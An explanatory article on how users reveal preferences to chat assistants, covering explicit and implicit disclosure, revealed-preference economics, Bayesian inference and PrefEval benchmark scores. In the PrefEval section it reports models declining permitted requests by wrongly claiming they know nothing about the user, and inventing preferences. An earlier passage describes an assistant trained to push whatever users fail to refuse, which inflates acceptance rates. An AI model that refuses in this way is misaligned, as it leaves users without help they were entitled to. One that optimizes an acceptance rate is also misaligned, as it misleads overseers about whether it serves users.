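# How users reveal their preferences to dialogue systems, directly and indirectly

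## What are explicit and implicit ways of revealing a preference?

A dialogue system is a program that people operate by talking or typing in ordinary language. The best-known ones, such as ChatGPT and Claude, run on large language models (LLMs), programs that learn to produce text from very large amounts of existing text. People ask them for restaurants, travel plans, code and advice, and a good answer often depends on who is asking. A *preference* is what a user would favour among possible answers, items or actions, whether or not the user has said so. The system can't observe a preference directly, so it must infer it from what the user says and does. Economists, market researchers and the builders of recommender systems (programs that propose films, songs or products) faced the same problem long before chatbots existed, and much of the vocabulary comes from them.

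In an example from *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the PrefEval test questions, a user who dislikes jazz later asks an assistant what to do in New Orleans. Jazz is one of the city's main attractions, so a generic answer will probably include it. Because the request doesn't mention the dislike, the assistant can avoid suggesting jazz only if it learned about the dislike earlier.

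A user who dislikes jazz can reveal this in several ways. The simplest is to say "I don't like jazz." The user might also say so when the assistant, helping to plan a birthday dinner, asks what music to avoid. If the assistant suggests a jazz cellar, a big-band brunch and a comedy show, the user might choose the comedy show without comment. If the assistant has already sent the user to a jazz bar in Chicago, the user might complain that the evening was two hours of noodling. The preference might also show up over several months without the user ever stating it. In March the user asks for a dinner playlist and has the Miles Davis tracks removed, in May the user mentions leaving a wedding party when the saxophonist stood up, and in June the user asks for a café with "no live trio, please."

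### Three distinctions

Researchers usually sort the ways users reveal preferences into "explicit" and "implicit". *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, gives the common definitions, in which users specify explicit preferences directly and a system infers implicit ones from behaviour or context. But the two words cover at least three separate questions, and researchers differ in which one they mean.

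*Explicit disclosure* means that the user states what they like, dislike or require. *Implicit disclosure* means that the user says or does something from which a preference can be inferred, without stating it. *Preference inference* means working out the preference from either kind of evidence.

Published test data do not always follow this distinction. In one of the dialogues that Zhao and colleagues label implicit, a user who dislikes pixel-art games picks the only game without pixel art from a list and remarks that the others "don't quite appeal to me". This disclosure is implicit because the user never gives the reason. In another, the user turns down three snacks and says they want to avoid anything with peanuts, which is an explicit statement. In a third, a school librarian talks at length about reading events and mentions in passing that they need gluten-free snacks because of a severe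 intolerance. The librarian's statement is easy to miss, but understanding it takes hardly any inference. A model could do well on items like the last two by noticing a single sentence, so its score would be weak evidence that it can interpret hints.

Other papers have stricter requirements for implicit preferences. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) includes the instructions given to a model for turning stated preferences into dialogues of about five turns. The user in the dialogue must never declare the preference, yet its strength and scope must match the original description exactly. These requirements are hard to meet together. For example, leaving a wedding party suggests a dislike of jazz, but hardly shows whether the dislike extends to jazz in the background of a restaurant. *CUE-Mem* (2026), a test of memory in conversations with pictures and sound, is stricter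 still. It allows implicit evidence only in images or audio, never in dialogue, so the remark about the wedding would not count.

A system can elicit both explicit and implicit preferences, so who starts the exchange is a separate question from which kind the user reveals. *Elicitation* covers the actions a system takes to get preferences out of a user, such as asking questions or showing options. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 do this in three ways. It asked open questions, such as what the user's hobbies are and what makes them captivating. It asked yes-or-no questions, such as whether the user enjoys articles about health. It also invented examples for the user to judge, such as an article on fusion cuisine that they might want to read. An answer to the open question is usually explicit disclosure. A "yes" to the fusion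 article is implicit, because the user might be drawn by the recipes, the cultural history or the title.

Li and colleagues also distinguish interactive methods, where the next question can depend on the last answer, from passive ones, where the user supplies everything at once, for example by writing a paragraph of instructions. Passive methods can miss preferences because people don't fully know their own tastes, find some of them hard to put into words, and fail to foresee the unusual cases in which they will matter. Someone who says they enjoy tennis articles may follow the professional circuit or may want a better serve.

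Some authors use "implicit" for this second question. In *Beyond Itinerary Planning* (2025), a benchmark of travel tasks, an implicit preference is one that the user knows about but the assistant cannot see until it asks. The test gives a simulated user, a program that plays the traveller, a profile that is hidden from the assistant (favourite cuisine, type of hotel, whether children are coming along). When the simulated user answers a question with "I want a small hotel near the station", the benchmark calls this an implicit preference even though the user has stated it directly.

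The remaining question is whether the evidence sits in one turn, meaning one message and its reply, or has to be put together from many. Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Natural Personalization*, wrote conversations that express the same preference in four ways:

- In a *direct statement* the user says it outright in a single turn.
- In a *contextualized mention* the user begins with some related everyday topic and says it outright along the way.
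- A *stylistic expression* has the same kind of build-up, but the user avoids words like "prefer" and "dislike" and relies on rhetorical questions, metaphors, contrasts or emotion.
- In *experience feedback* the user is at first willing to try something, then has an experience that shapes the preference, and reveals it bit by bit over several sessions, so that no single session gives it away.

Guo and colleagues arrange these ways of revealing a preference on one scale from explicit to implicit, but more than one thing changes along it. A contextualized mention is still explicit, but it comes in a longer conversation than a direct statement. A stylistic expression has much the same format as a contextualized mention, but its wording is less explicit. Only experience feedback requires the assistant to combine evidence across sessions. If a model does worse at the implicit end of the scale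 than at the explicit end, the difference alone cannot show whether the cause is the indirect wording or the spread of evidence across sessions.

With the questions kept apart, the jazz cases look like this:

| How the dislike comes out | Does the user put it into words? | Who starts? | Where is the evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain statement | Yes | User | One turn |
| Answer to a question | Yes | System | A question and its answer |
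| Rejection of offered options | No | System, by showing options | A list and the choice from it |
| Complaint about an earlier reply | Partly: the user faults the evening, not jazz as such | User | The complaint and the reply it refers to |
| Hints over several conversations | No | User | Many turns, months apart |

### Stated and revealed preferences

Economists have a similar-looking pair of terms. In the *Journal of Choice Modelling*, Louviere, Flynn and Carson describe *stated preferences* as those people express in a survey, and *revealed preferences* as those researchers derive from watching behaviour in real markets.

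The idea of revealed preference goes back to the economist Paul Samuelson in 1938. A shopper who buys one basket of goods when another cost no more has shown a preference for the first, and nobody needs to ask about feelings. Samuelson hoped to free the theory of the consumer "from any vestigial traces of the utility concept" (quoted in Isaac's lecture notes), where utility means the satisfaction that a consumer supposedly seeks to maximize.

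Stated preference methods are about as old. Ben-Akiva, McFadden and Train (2019), in *Foundations of Stated Preference Elicitation*, trace them to a 1931 paper by the psychologist Leon Thurstone, who proposed asking people how many pairs of shoes, together with six hats, would be as good as eight hats and eight pairs of shoes. Economists of the time doubted that answers given outside a market could predict what people do inside one. Ben-Akiva and colleagues still consider this the main risk of "just asking", but they note that the researcher controls the choices on offer and can learn more about the structure of people's tastes than purchases alone would show.

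A stated preference can be implicit, as in choice-based conjoint analysis. In this method, a survey shows people a series of menus and asks them to pick one product from each. The products might be paper towels that differ in price, number of sheets, absorbency, wet strength and brand. Respondents who pick a stronger, more expensive towel don't say how much they value strength, so the analyst infers it from many such picks. Economists still call the result a stated preference because the menus are hypothetical. Similarly, a user who hates jazz might pick a comedy show from a list. Economists would call this a stated preference if the list was part of a survey, and a revealed preference if the user then bought the ticket. In both cases, the user discloses the preference implicitly.

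### Explicit and implicit feedback

Builders of recommender systems distinguish ratings from behaviour. *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets* (Hu, Koren and Volinsky, 2008) describes *explicit feedback* as input that users give about their interest in a product, such as star ratings on Netflix or presses of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons on a TiVo video recorder. *Implicit feedback* is behaviour that indirectly reflects an opinion: purchases, browsing, searches and mouse movements. Ratings are easier to interpret, but many users never give them, whereas systems can collect behaviour without any effort from the user.

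Hu and colleagues built a television show recommender from viewing records alone, and found that such records differ from ratings in kind as well as quality. They contain no clear negatives. Someone who never watched a show may dislike it, may never have heard of it, or may have been out that evening. The positives are noisy too, since a television can be on while the viewer sleeps, and a purchase can be a gift. Watching something more often also doesn't mean liking it more, since people may watch a favourite film once and a tolerable series every week. Repeated viewing does, however, give more confidence that the behaviour was not accidental.

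Their model therefore splits each observation in two. Let *r* be the number of times a user watched a show in full, with 0.7 standing for 70% of one showing. The assumed preference *p* is 1 if *r* is above zero and 0 otherwise. The confidence in that assumption is

*c* = 1 + α*r*,

where α is a constant; a value of 40 worked well in their experiments. A user who saw 70% of a show gets *p* = 1 with confidence 29, and one who saw it twice gets *p* = 1 with confidence 81. For a show the user never watched, *p* is 0 and the confidence is only 1. When the model learns to predict *p*, it weights each error by *c*, so it can contradict a never-watched show cheaply and a twice-watched one only at a price.

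A conversation can supply some of the missing evidence about what users dislike. A user who reads a list that includes a jazz cellar and picks the comedy show must at least have known that the jazz was available, whereas a viewer who never watched a programme may not have known it was on. The user may still have had a reason other than disliking jazz, such as the comedy show being cheaper.

Explicit feedback also differs from explicit disclosure. A user who presses thumbs-down under a reply that recommends jazz clubs gives explicit feedback on the reply but discloses something about jazz only implicitly, because the user might equally have disliked the prices, the length of the answer or a wrong address.

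### What an assistant must do with a preference

According to Zhao and colleagues, an assistant that has received the evidence still needs four abilities to give the jazz hater a suitable answer about New Orleans. It must infer the preference from what the user said or did, and recall it later, perhaps after long stretches of talk about other things. It must then give an answer that fits the preference (*preference following*), and do all this without a reminder (*proactiveness*).

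Their paper calls the second ability long-context retrieval. *Retrieval* more often means a technique that supports that ability, in which a separate program finds the earlier turns most similar to the current request and gives them to the model.

Suppose the assistant recommends a jazz club. The user can't tell from the recommendation which of four errors led to it. The assistant may have read the choice of the comedy show as a love of comedy and never inferred the dislike. It may have inferred the dislike but lost track of it fifty turns later. It may have remembered the dislike but included the club anyway because every guide to New Orleans does. Or it may be able to account for the user's tastes when told to, but have answered this question as if it came from a stranger.

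Researchers can sometimes tell the cases apart by looking at the reply or by changing the conditions. If the reply mentions the dislike but recommends the club anyway, the model inferred and recalled the preference but failed to follow it. If adding a sentence that asks the model to consider earlier preferences fixes the reply, the model probably lacked proactiveness. Zhao and colleagues interpret their own results this way. This second test is imperfect because the reminder also indicates that there is something to look for, so it may help the model find the preference as well as use it. The right repair depends on the cause, since better search through old conversations does not help an assistant that misunderstood the user.

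Misreading people's preferences does more harm in training, because developers adjust models based on people's ratings and choices, and a model ends up optimizing whatever its developers took those signals to mean. Economists face a similar problem when they infer preferences from people's choices, which they call revealed preferences. In *How Are Preferences Revealed?*, Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008) distinguish the preferences that would explain a person's actions from *normative preferences*, which represent the person's actual interests. They expect the two to differ when choices are passive or complex, when people have little experience to learn from, when marketing influences them, and when costs and benefits come at different times.

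Their evidence on passive choice comes from retirement savings at four companies. When employees had to sign up for the savings plan, between 25% and 43% had joined six months after being hired. When the company enrolled everyone who did not opt out, the figure was 86% to 96%. It is very unlikely that employees' wish to save doubled because the form changed. Training an assistant to count every suggestion that users let stand as one they wanted would similarly mistake inaction for preference. The assistant would learn to propose whatever people do not get round to refusing. Its acceptance rate would then rise, so anyone judging the system by that rate would find the error hard to spot.

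## What can be inferred in principle from a statement or a choice?

How strongly something a user says or does indicates a preference depends on how much more likely a user with that preference would be to say or do it than a user without it. For example, staying in a company savings plan is weak evidence of a wish to save, because many employees without that wish would stay in too. Bayes' rule, a basic result of probability theory, expresses this comparison mathematically.

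Let θ (theta) stand for one possible preference and *e* for a piece of evidence, such as a remark or a booking. The *prior* P(θ) is the probability that the system gives θ before it sees the evidence. The *likelihood* P(*e* | θ) is the probability that a user with preference θ would produce this evidence. The *posterior* P(θ | *e*) is the probability of θ after taking the evidence into account:

P(θ | *e*) = P(*e* | θ) × P(θ) / P(*e*)

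The denominator P(*e*) is the sum of P(*e* | θ) × P(θ) over all the preferences under consideration, which makes the posteriors sum to 1. If every kind of user is equally likely to produce the evidence, the posterior equals the prior, no matter how much of that evidence the system collects. The rule describes how beliefs should change, but whether language models follow it is an empirical question.

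### A chooser who makes mistakes

Bayes' rule does not supply the likelihoods. For those, the system needs a model of how people with a given preference behave. It could assume that people always take the option they like best, but then a single slip of the finger would rule out the user's real preference for good. Researchers commonly assume a *noisily rational* chooser instead, who favours better options but sometimes takes a worse one:

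P(*c* | θ, *C*) = exp(β × *U*(*c*, θ)) / Σ exp(β × *U*(*c′*, θ))

*C* is the set of options, and *c* is the one the user picks. The utility *U*(*c*, θ) is a number for how much a user with preference θ values *c*. The sum in the denominator runs over every option *c′* in *C*, so the probability of picking *c* is proportional to exp(β × *U*(*c*, θ)), where exp is the exponential function.

The remaining symbol, β (beta), measures how reliably the user picks the option they value most. At β = 0 the user picks at random, and when β is large they pick the best option nearly every time. In between, they make large mistakes less often than small ones. Since β and the utilities appear only as a product, doubling every utility has the same effect as doubling β, so a value of β means little unless the scale of the utilities is known.

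Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) give one justification for the formula in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*. If we know only that a person's choices fall, on average, within some margin of the best available, the noisily rational rule has the highest entropy of all the choice rules that fit, so it assumes the least else about the person. A wider margin corresponds to a lower β.

### Three flights

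Suppose an assistant offers a cheap slow flight, an expensive fast one, and one in between on both price and speed. It assigns equal probability to three types of user and sets β to 1. Users who care about price value the flights at 2, 0 and 1, in that order, those who care about speed value them at 0, 2 and 1, and indifferent users value each at 1.

The user picks the cheap flight. The likelihood of this choice is exp(2) / (exp(2) + exp(0) + exp(1)), or 7.39 / 11.11 = 0.665, for the price-minded type, 0.090 for the time-minded type, and 0.333 for the indifferent one. With equal priors, each type's posterior is its likelihood divided by the sum of all three, so the probability that the user is price-minded rises from 0.33 to 0.61.

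| User type | Chance of picking the cheap flight | Chance of saying "I want the cheapest" (assumed) | Posterior after one pick | After two picks | After the statement alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price-minded | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Time-minded | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Indifferent | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.11 |

The fall in entropy also measures how much the assistant has learned. Entropy is the sum of −*p* × log₂ *p* over the types, where *p* is the probability of each type. Its unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin. Three equally likely types have an entropy of 1.58 bits. After the pick, 1.25 bits remain, so the choice has provided 0.33 bits of information. Picking the middling flight would have provided only 0.02 bits, because all three types take that flight fairly often.

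If the user picks the cheap flight a second time, the probability that they are the price-minded type rises to 0.79, and the total information gained rises to 0.76 bits. This assumes that the two picks are independent given the type. If the user rebooked out of habit, or because an employer's travel policy required it, the second pick would add less information.

Suppose instead that the user picks nothing but says "I want the cheapest." If users of the three types say this with probabilities 0.8, 0.05 and 0.1, the probability that the user is the price-minded type rises to 0.84. The assistant gains 0.81 bits of information, slightly more than from two bookings.

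That conclusion depends entirely on the assumed likelihoods. If indifferent users also tend to say "the cheapest", perhaps to settle the matter quickly, the probability that they say it might be 0.4 instead of 0.1. The probability of the price-minded type would then rise to only 0.64, and the yield would drop to 0.46 bits. The likelihoods of the picks are also assumed, since they follow from the chosen utilities and β. Even with a perfectly rational user, one pick could not raise the probability of the price-minded type above 0.75, because an indifferent user would still take the cheap flight a third of the time.

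### Statements and corrections as choices

The formula requires a set of options, but a user who speaks or complains has not visibly chosen from one. Jeon and colleagues argue that the user has still chosen, often implicitly, from the things they could have said or done. They call this *reward-rational choice*, where "reward" is the robotics word for utility. In their examples, a robot's behaviour is a path through a room, but an assistant's answers or bookings can replace the paths.

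In this framework, the *choice set* contains everything the person could have done. The *grounding function* ψ (psi) translates each option into robot behaviours, because a sentence or a button press has no utility of its own. The likelihood of an option *c* is proportional to exp(β × *U*(ψ(*c*), θ)). If an option corresponds to several behaviours, the formula uses their average utility.

| What the person does | Choice set | What each option stands for |
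|---|---|---|
| Compares two behaviours | The two behaviours | Itself |
| Pushes the robot's arm aside | Every push the person could have given | The robot's path, bent to fit the push |
| Switches the robot off | Switching it off, or doing nothing | Stopping there, or carrying on as planned |
| Gives an instruction in words | Every instruction the person might have given | All the behaviours that satisfy the instruction |
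| Rewards or punishes | Reward, or punishment | What the robot did, or what the person had expected |

The last row suggests reading a thumbs-down in a chat as the user's comparison of the reply with the one they expected. A decent answer could then get a thumbs-down from someone who hoped for a better one.

Treating words as a choice also helps with instructions whose literal meaning permits too much. A robot could obey "Do not go into the water" by never moving. But a person who wanted it to stay put would probably have said so, and their choice of other words counts against that reading. Linguists call it *pragmatic* reasoning when a listener considers what the speaker could have said but did not. Someone who hears "I ate some of the cookies" similarly concludes that a few are left.

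Since every signal now has a likelihood of the same form, a system can combine signals by multiplying their likelihoods, as with the two flight picks. It can also give each kind of signal its own β. The type of signal can itself be evidence. If a person switches a robot off instead of correcting it, that suggests that a correction could not have fixed the planned behaviour.

Researchers still build on the framework. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) simulated six kinds of feedback in ten virtual environments, most of which involved walking robots or road traffic. Descriptions, which assign a value to a whole group of similar situations, generally trained the best agents. But the simulation computed these descriptions from the true rewards, so the result shows how much a good description can contain but doesn't show whether people would give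 such good ones.

With literal grounding, the framework would give the flight statement no advantage over the pick. If the user can name any of the three flights, and "I want the cheapest" only identifies the cheap one, the statement has the same likelihood as the pick and the posterior is again 0.61. To reach 0.84, the assistant has to assume that people choose their words to do more than identify a flight.

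### What the wording adds to the choice

Choices are ambiguous mainly because each option combines several features. *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (Lin, Fried and colleagues, 2022) discusses a user who tells a booking assistant "I'd like the JetBlue flight" when that flight is also expensive. The booking alone does not show whether the user chose the flight for its airline or its price. The user may be loyal to JetBlue, may take a high price as a sign of comfort, or may prefer low fares but like JetBlue enough to pay more. If all three kinds of user would be equally likely to book this flight, the booking does not change the relative odds of the three explanations. The assistant would have to see choices where JetBlue is not the expensive option, such as one between a cheap JetBlue flight and an expensive Delta flight.

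The wording can separate them sooner. The user could have said "the expensive one" and would have got the same seat, so the choice of words suggests that the airline mattered. Lin and colleagues build this into their model of the speaker:

P(*u* | θ, *M*) = α × P_action(*u* | θ, *M*) + (1 − α) × P_reward(*u* | θ)

Here *u* is the utterance, and *M* is the situation, meaning the flights on offer. P_action is the probability that a speaker who only wants the right flight booked now would say *u*. P_reward is the probability that a speaker describing their general tastes would say *u*, whatever flights are on offer. The weight α (alpha) lies between 0 and 1 and measures how nearsighted the speaker is, meaning how much they focus on the current booking.

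An example with invented numbers shows how α affects the inference. Suppose the assistant thinks the user is equally likely to prefer JetBlue or expensive flights. Both phrases identify the flight equally well, so P_action is 0.5 for "the JetBlue flight" whichever preference the user has. If asked about their tastes, users who prefer JetBlue would use that phrase with probability 0.9, and users who prefer expensive flights would use it with probability 0.1. At α = 1, the phrase only serves to book the flight, so the probability that the user prefers JetBlue stays at 0.5. That probability rises to 0.7 at α = 0.5 and to 0.9 at α = 0.

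To test the model, Lin and colleagues collected FlightPref, a dataset of 813 games containing 2,568 utterances. In each game, one paid online worker played a traveller with made-up tastes, expressed as weights on eight features such as airline, price and number of stops. The traveller saw three flights and described the one they wanted. In later rounds, which used new flights, a second worker playing the assistant could book a flight immediately or ask for another description. A correct booking earned 25 points, a wrong one lost 100 and a request for help lost 20, so the traveller had an incentive to teach the assistant. Some travellers described a single flight ("i like the flight that is $64"), while others gave something closer to a general rule ("anything but american").

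The computer model then took the assistant's place. After each round it estimated the traveller's weights and used them to choose a flight from each of 1,000 random sets of three. Random guessing would pick the traveller's favourite a third of the time. A version that learned only from the flight each utterance referred to, as most earlier methods did, picked it 52.8% of the time. A version that learned only from the description of tastes reached 57.8%, and the full model, with α at 0.5, reached 59.1%. For comparison, a program given the exact values of three of the eight weights and no information about the others would score 60.2%.

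Most of the gain over the action-only version thus came from the wording. The words helped most early in a game, because travellers tended to mention their strongest likes and dislikes. Later, travellers often repeated themselves, while each new flight they wanted gave fresh evidence about every feature, including those they never mentioned. Some utterances suited one version far better than the other. A program that always used the better version for each round would have scored 62.9%, so a fixed α leaves some of the evidence unused.

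The scores date from 2022 and come from models built on BERT, an early language model, so the differences between versions matter more than the absolute scores. The setting also favours learning from what people say. Lin and colleagues tested on the 91 games in which the two players had understood each other best, and the scoring rewarded travellers for explaining themselves, which a real customer in a hurry has less reason to do.

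There is separate evidence that people adjust their words to how far ahead they are looking. *How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) analysed the advice that 99 people gave to imaginary tourists picking mushrooms. If a tourist would visit only the patch in view, participants mostly named a mushroom to pick. If the tourist would go on to unknown patches, they mostly described a feature, such as how good or bad spotted mushrooms are. A listener program that used the type of utterance to infer how far ahead the speaker was looking earned an average of 0.94 points per later choice, against 0.79 for one that took the words literally. Programs that assumed a fixed horizon for every speaker earned 0.83 and 0.91. An assistant may therefore do better to estimate α for each user, or even each remark, than to fix it in advance.

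Newer systems use large language models to supply the likelihoods, since nobody can list everything a user might say. *Where and What* (2026) compares two hypotheses for each item it might recommend: that the user likes it and that the user dislikes it. A language model simulates how the user would behave under each hypothesis, and the ratio of the two likelihoods is the evidence. *QuickLAP* (2025) combines a person's words with their physical corrections of a robot. One language model identifies which features the words refer to, and another estimates how the robot's estimate of the preference should change. When confidence in this reading is low, the method gives the words less weight relative to the correction. Both methods still use Bayes' rule, but any errors in how the language models represent the way people talk carry over into the results.

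### Where the inference goes wrong

All these calculations assume that the system knows what the user was choosing from. If the expensive fast flight was at the bottom of the screen and the user never scrolled down to it, the user chose the cheap flight over only one other. The correct posterior for the price-minded type is then 0.49, but an assistant that assumes the user considered all three flights arrives at 0.61. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive bag of peanuts because its flashy packaging keeps them from noticing a cheaper one. A robot that assumes the shopper considered both bags wrongly infers that the shopper likes flashy packaging and high prices.

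A system that is wrong about which options a person had can, in the worst case, learn the opposite of the truth. Suppose a traveller who hates early starts takes a six o'clock flight because their company's booking site shows only flights at five and six in the morning. An assistant that thinks the options were six, nine and noon will conclude that the traveller likes early mornings. Freedman and colleagues produced errors of this kind in simulations on small grid maps. The robot's average loss from assuming the wrong choice set was 2.06 when its set and the person's each contained options missing from the other and only the robot's contained the best one. The average loss was 0.23 when the robot's set also included everything the person could choose, and about zero when the sets differed but both contained the best option.

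Freedman and colleagues therefore suggest assuming a choice set that is too large rather than too small. *I Know What You Meant* (2020) recommends the opposite. In its example, an inexperienced user guides a robot arm carrying a cup and cannot keep the cup upright. If the robot includes perfect demonstrations among the user's options, it infers that the user wants to spill. A larger set is less likely to omit an option the person considered, but it can lead to wrong inferences if it adds a better option that the person could not carry out. An assistant that shows its own short list of options avoids much of this problem, although people can overlook an option in plain view, as the peanut buyer did.

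A wrong value of β distorts the inference even when the choice set is right. Suppose a time-minded user taps the cheap flight by mistake. An assistant that assumes β = 1 lowers the probability of the time-minded type from 0.33 to 0.08, which a few later choices can correct, while one that assumes β = 3 lowers it to 0.002. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) prove that after a suboptimal choice, the likelihood of the person's true preferences shrinks exponentially as the assumed β rises. They advise erring towards a low value, because that mainly makes the system slower to settle on what the user prefers.

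They also tried estimating β from tasks in which the person's goal was already known. In a study with seven people, this improved learning from demonstrations that participants had to give through deliberately slippery controls. It made little difference for simple comparisons, which participants answered almost perfectly. The right β therefore depends on both the person and how hard the form of feedback is to give. No β can account for every systematic bias. In simulations of people who overestimated the chance of good outcomes, the fitted β did no better than the default.

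Users may also change their behaviour to influence what a system learns about them. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) gave 750 people a custom music player and told them different things about how it learned their tastes. Those who heard that it mainly used likes and dislikes pressed those buttons 1.9 times as often as those who heard that it mainly used listening time. Nearly half said they also adapted their behaviour on real platforms, and some ignored songs they liked so that they wouldn't get too many similar ones. A system that treats such a skip as dislike infers the opposite of the listener's preference. The traveller who words a request so that the assistant will learn from it is also being strategic, but this helps the assistant because its model of the speaker accounts for the strategy. To do the same, a music player would need information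 on what each listener believes about how it works.

Politeness can also make people's words differ from their opinions. *Polite Speech Emerges From Competing Social Goals* (Yoon, Tessler and colleagues, 2020) models a speaker who wants to be informative, to be kind and to make a good impression. In the paper's example, a speaker who calls a friend's poem "terrible" is probably right, since no one would say that to be kind. But the speaker might say "amazing" because the poem is excellent or only to be kind, so the listener has to infer the speaker's motive and opinion together. Users may feel less need to spare an assistant's feelings than a friend's. Still, if a user says that a hotel "wasn't bad", an assistant that takes the words at face value may book it again for someone who didn't want to go back.

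## How does the form of disclosure change benchmark scores?

Language models usually follow a preference more reliably when the user states it than when the user only hints at it. Two benchmarks, PrefEval (2025) and RealPref (2026), measure the difference by expressing the same preference in several ways and then asking the same question. A model may score lower on hints because it misunderstood them, lost track of them, or failed to use them, so a lower score alone does not prove misunderstanding.

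### One preference in three forms

Zhao and colleagues built PrefEval from 1,000 pairs of a preference and a later query, covering 20 everyday topics such as hotels, fitness and pets. Each preference comes in three forms, which makes 3,000 test items. For a user who avoids restaurants that serve gluten because of a severe intolerance, the forms are:

- An *explicit statement*, in which the user says exactly that in one sentence.
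- A *choice-based dialogue* of two turns. The user asks for lunch near the office, and the assistant suggests a salad bar with many gluten-free choices, a panini shop, an Italian restaurant known for its pasta, and a pub with burgers and beer. The user picks the salad bar and says the other options "don't work for me."
- A *persona-driven dialogue* of four to eight turns. A school librarian plans a reading event and a trip to a bookshop, and mentions in passing a liking for places with a café that sells gluten-free snacks, because of a severe intolerance.

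Later the user says they are visiting Rome and asks for must-try local restaurants. A generic answer would recommend plenty of pasta and pizza. To find queries like this one, Zhao and colleagues had Claude 3 Sonnet generate about 10,000 pairs of preferences and queries, then had five models answer the queries without seeing the preferences. The researchers favoured pairs whose answers most often violated the preference. Human reviewers also removed queries that revealed the preference or were unanswerable.

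The benchmark separates the disclosure from the query with unrelated turns from real chatbot conversations. The longest version has 300 of these turns, or about 100,000 tokens (the words and word fragments that models process).

A *model judge*, which is a language model that grades another model's answers, then checks four things. Does the reply violate the preference? Does it mention a preference? If so, is it the wrong one? Does the reply give useful advice? The answers combine into four types of error:

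| Error | What happens in the reply |
|---|---|
| Preference-unaware violation | It breaks the preference and never mentions it |
| Preference hallucination | It mentions a preference the user doesn't have and breaks the real one |
| Inconsistency | It states the preference correctly and breaks it anyway |
| Unhelpful response | It gives no real advice, often with an apology for not knowing the user's preferences |

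A reply counts as correct if Claude 3 Sonnet, the judge, finds none of these errors in it. In samples of 100 replies per form, its verdicts matched those of human annotators for 97% of replies to explicit statements, 96% for persona-driven dialogues and 92% for choice-based dialogues. Its mistakes could therefore create or hide a gap of a few points between forms, but not a gap of twenty points.

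### When models ignore preferences

Zhao and colleagues first tested models *zero-shot*, meaning with no added instruction, example or reminder about preferences. Accuracy fell from about 80% when the query came straight after an explicit statement of preference to below 30% when five unrelated turns came in between.

The paper's headline result, that most models fall below 10% at ten turns, holds for restaurant queries. Eight of the ten models scored below 10% on these, while OpenAI's o1-preview reached 50%. Across all 20 topics, the six models with full results scored slightly higher, at 10% to 17%. On the two implicit forms, they scored 6% to 11%.

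These scores are too low to show much about the form of disclosure. Some generic answers happen to suit the user, so even a model that never used preferences would get a few items right. It would probably score between 5% and 8%, since two Claude 3 models scored in that range when 300 turns separated disclosure and query. The zero-shot results on implicit forms are close to this floor, and if a model already ignores plain statements, its score can't fall much further when the user switches to hints.

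A reminder changes the picture. Zhao and colleagues added one sentence after the query, asking the model to take the earlier discussion into account and to give an answer consistent with the user's preference. Claude 3 Sonnet's accuracy on explicit statements at ten turns rose from 13% to 99%. It had evidently been able to find and understand the statement all along, and had lacked only the proactiveness to use it. With the reminder in place, differences between the forms also became visible:

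| Model (reminder, 10 turns) | Explicit statement | Choice-based dialogue | Persona-driven dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 99% | 91% | 93% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 92% | 80% | 61% |
| Llama 3 8B | 85% | 67% | 57% |
| Llama 3 70B | 46% | 50% | 21% |
| Mistral 7B | 90% | 69% | 72% |
| Mistral 8x7B | 93% | 76% | 85% |

The average scores are 84% for statements, 72% for choices and 65% for persona-driven dialogues. Zhao and colleagues observe that the Claude and Llama models had more trouble with persona-driven dialogues, and the Mistral models with choices. The pattern has exceptions. Claude 3 Sonnet did slightly better on persona-driven dialogues at ten turns, but 11 points worse at 70 turns. Llama 3 70B did a little better on choices than on statements.

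The size of the gap also depends on the instruction. In another condition, called self-critic, the model wrote an answer, checked it against the user's preferences, and revised it. This averaged 86% on explicit statements, about as well as the reminder, but only 44% and 43% on the implicit forms. One likely reason is that the model was told to look for preferences "stated earlier in the conversation." A model that took this literally would skip a preference that the user had shown only by choosing a salad bar. The reminder referred more loosely to the earlier discussion.

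With extra instructions, models less often violated a preference by overlooking it, but they began to invent preferences, or to state the right one and then violate it. Claude 3 Sonnet often declined to answer on the mistaken grounds that it had no information about the user.

### Distance and retrieval

In the main tests, the preference comes at the start of the conversation, so adding unrelated turns puts it further from the query. Claude 3 Sonnet's scores show how the effect of this distance depends on the form of disclosure. In the retrieval rows, the prompt also includes the five earlier exchanges most similar to the query and an instruction to respect any preferences in them.

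| Claude 3 Sonnet | Explicit statement | Choice-based dialogue | Persona-driven dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder, 10 turns | 99% | 91% | 93% |
| Reminder, 70 turns | 87% | 77% | 66% |
| Reminder, 300 turns | 55% | 55% | 56% |
| Retrieval, 10 turns | 92% | 91% | 80% |
| Retrieval, 70 turns | 78% | 80% | 65% |
| Retrieval, 300 turns | 70% | 66% | 66% |

With the reminder, the gap between forms of disclosure widened at 70 turns and was gone at 300. The main problem at 300 turns was probably finding the right passage. A dialogue of several turns may be easier to find than a single sentence, which would offset the dialogue's vaguer content. Claude 3 Haiku scored higher on choices (37%) than on statements (32%) at 300 turns.

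Retrieval helped most when the model had the most text to search. At ten turns, it did no better than the reminder on statements and choices, and 14 points worse on persona-driven dialogues. This is probably because the search compares topics. A request for lunch places resembles a later question about restaurants in Rome, but the librarian's remark about gluten came up in an exchange about bookshops, so the search can easily miss it.

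Adding turns between the preference and the query lowered scores for some models more than for others. On restaurant queries with explicit statements and a reminder, GPT-4o fell from 98% at ten turns to 23% at 300 turns, roughly the same range as the other models. But o1-preview, which produces a long chain of reasoning before it answers, scored 98% at both distances.

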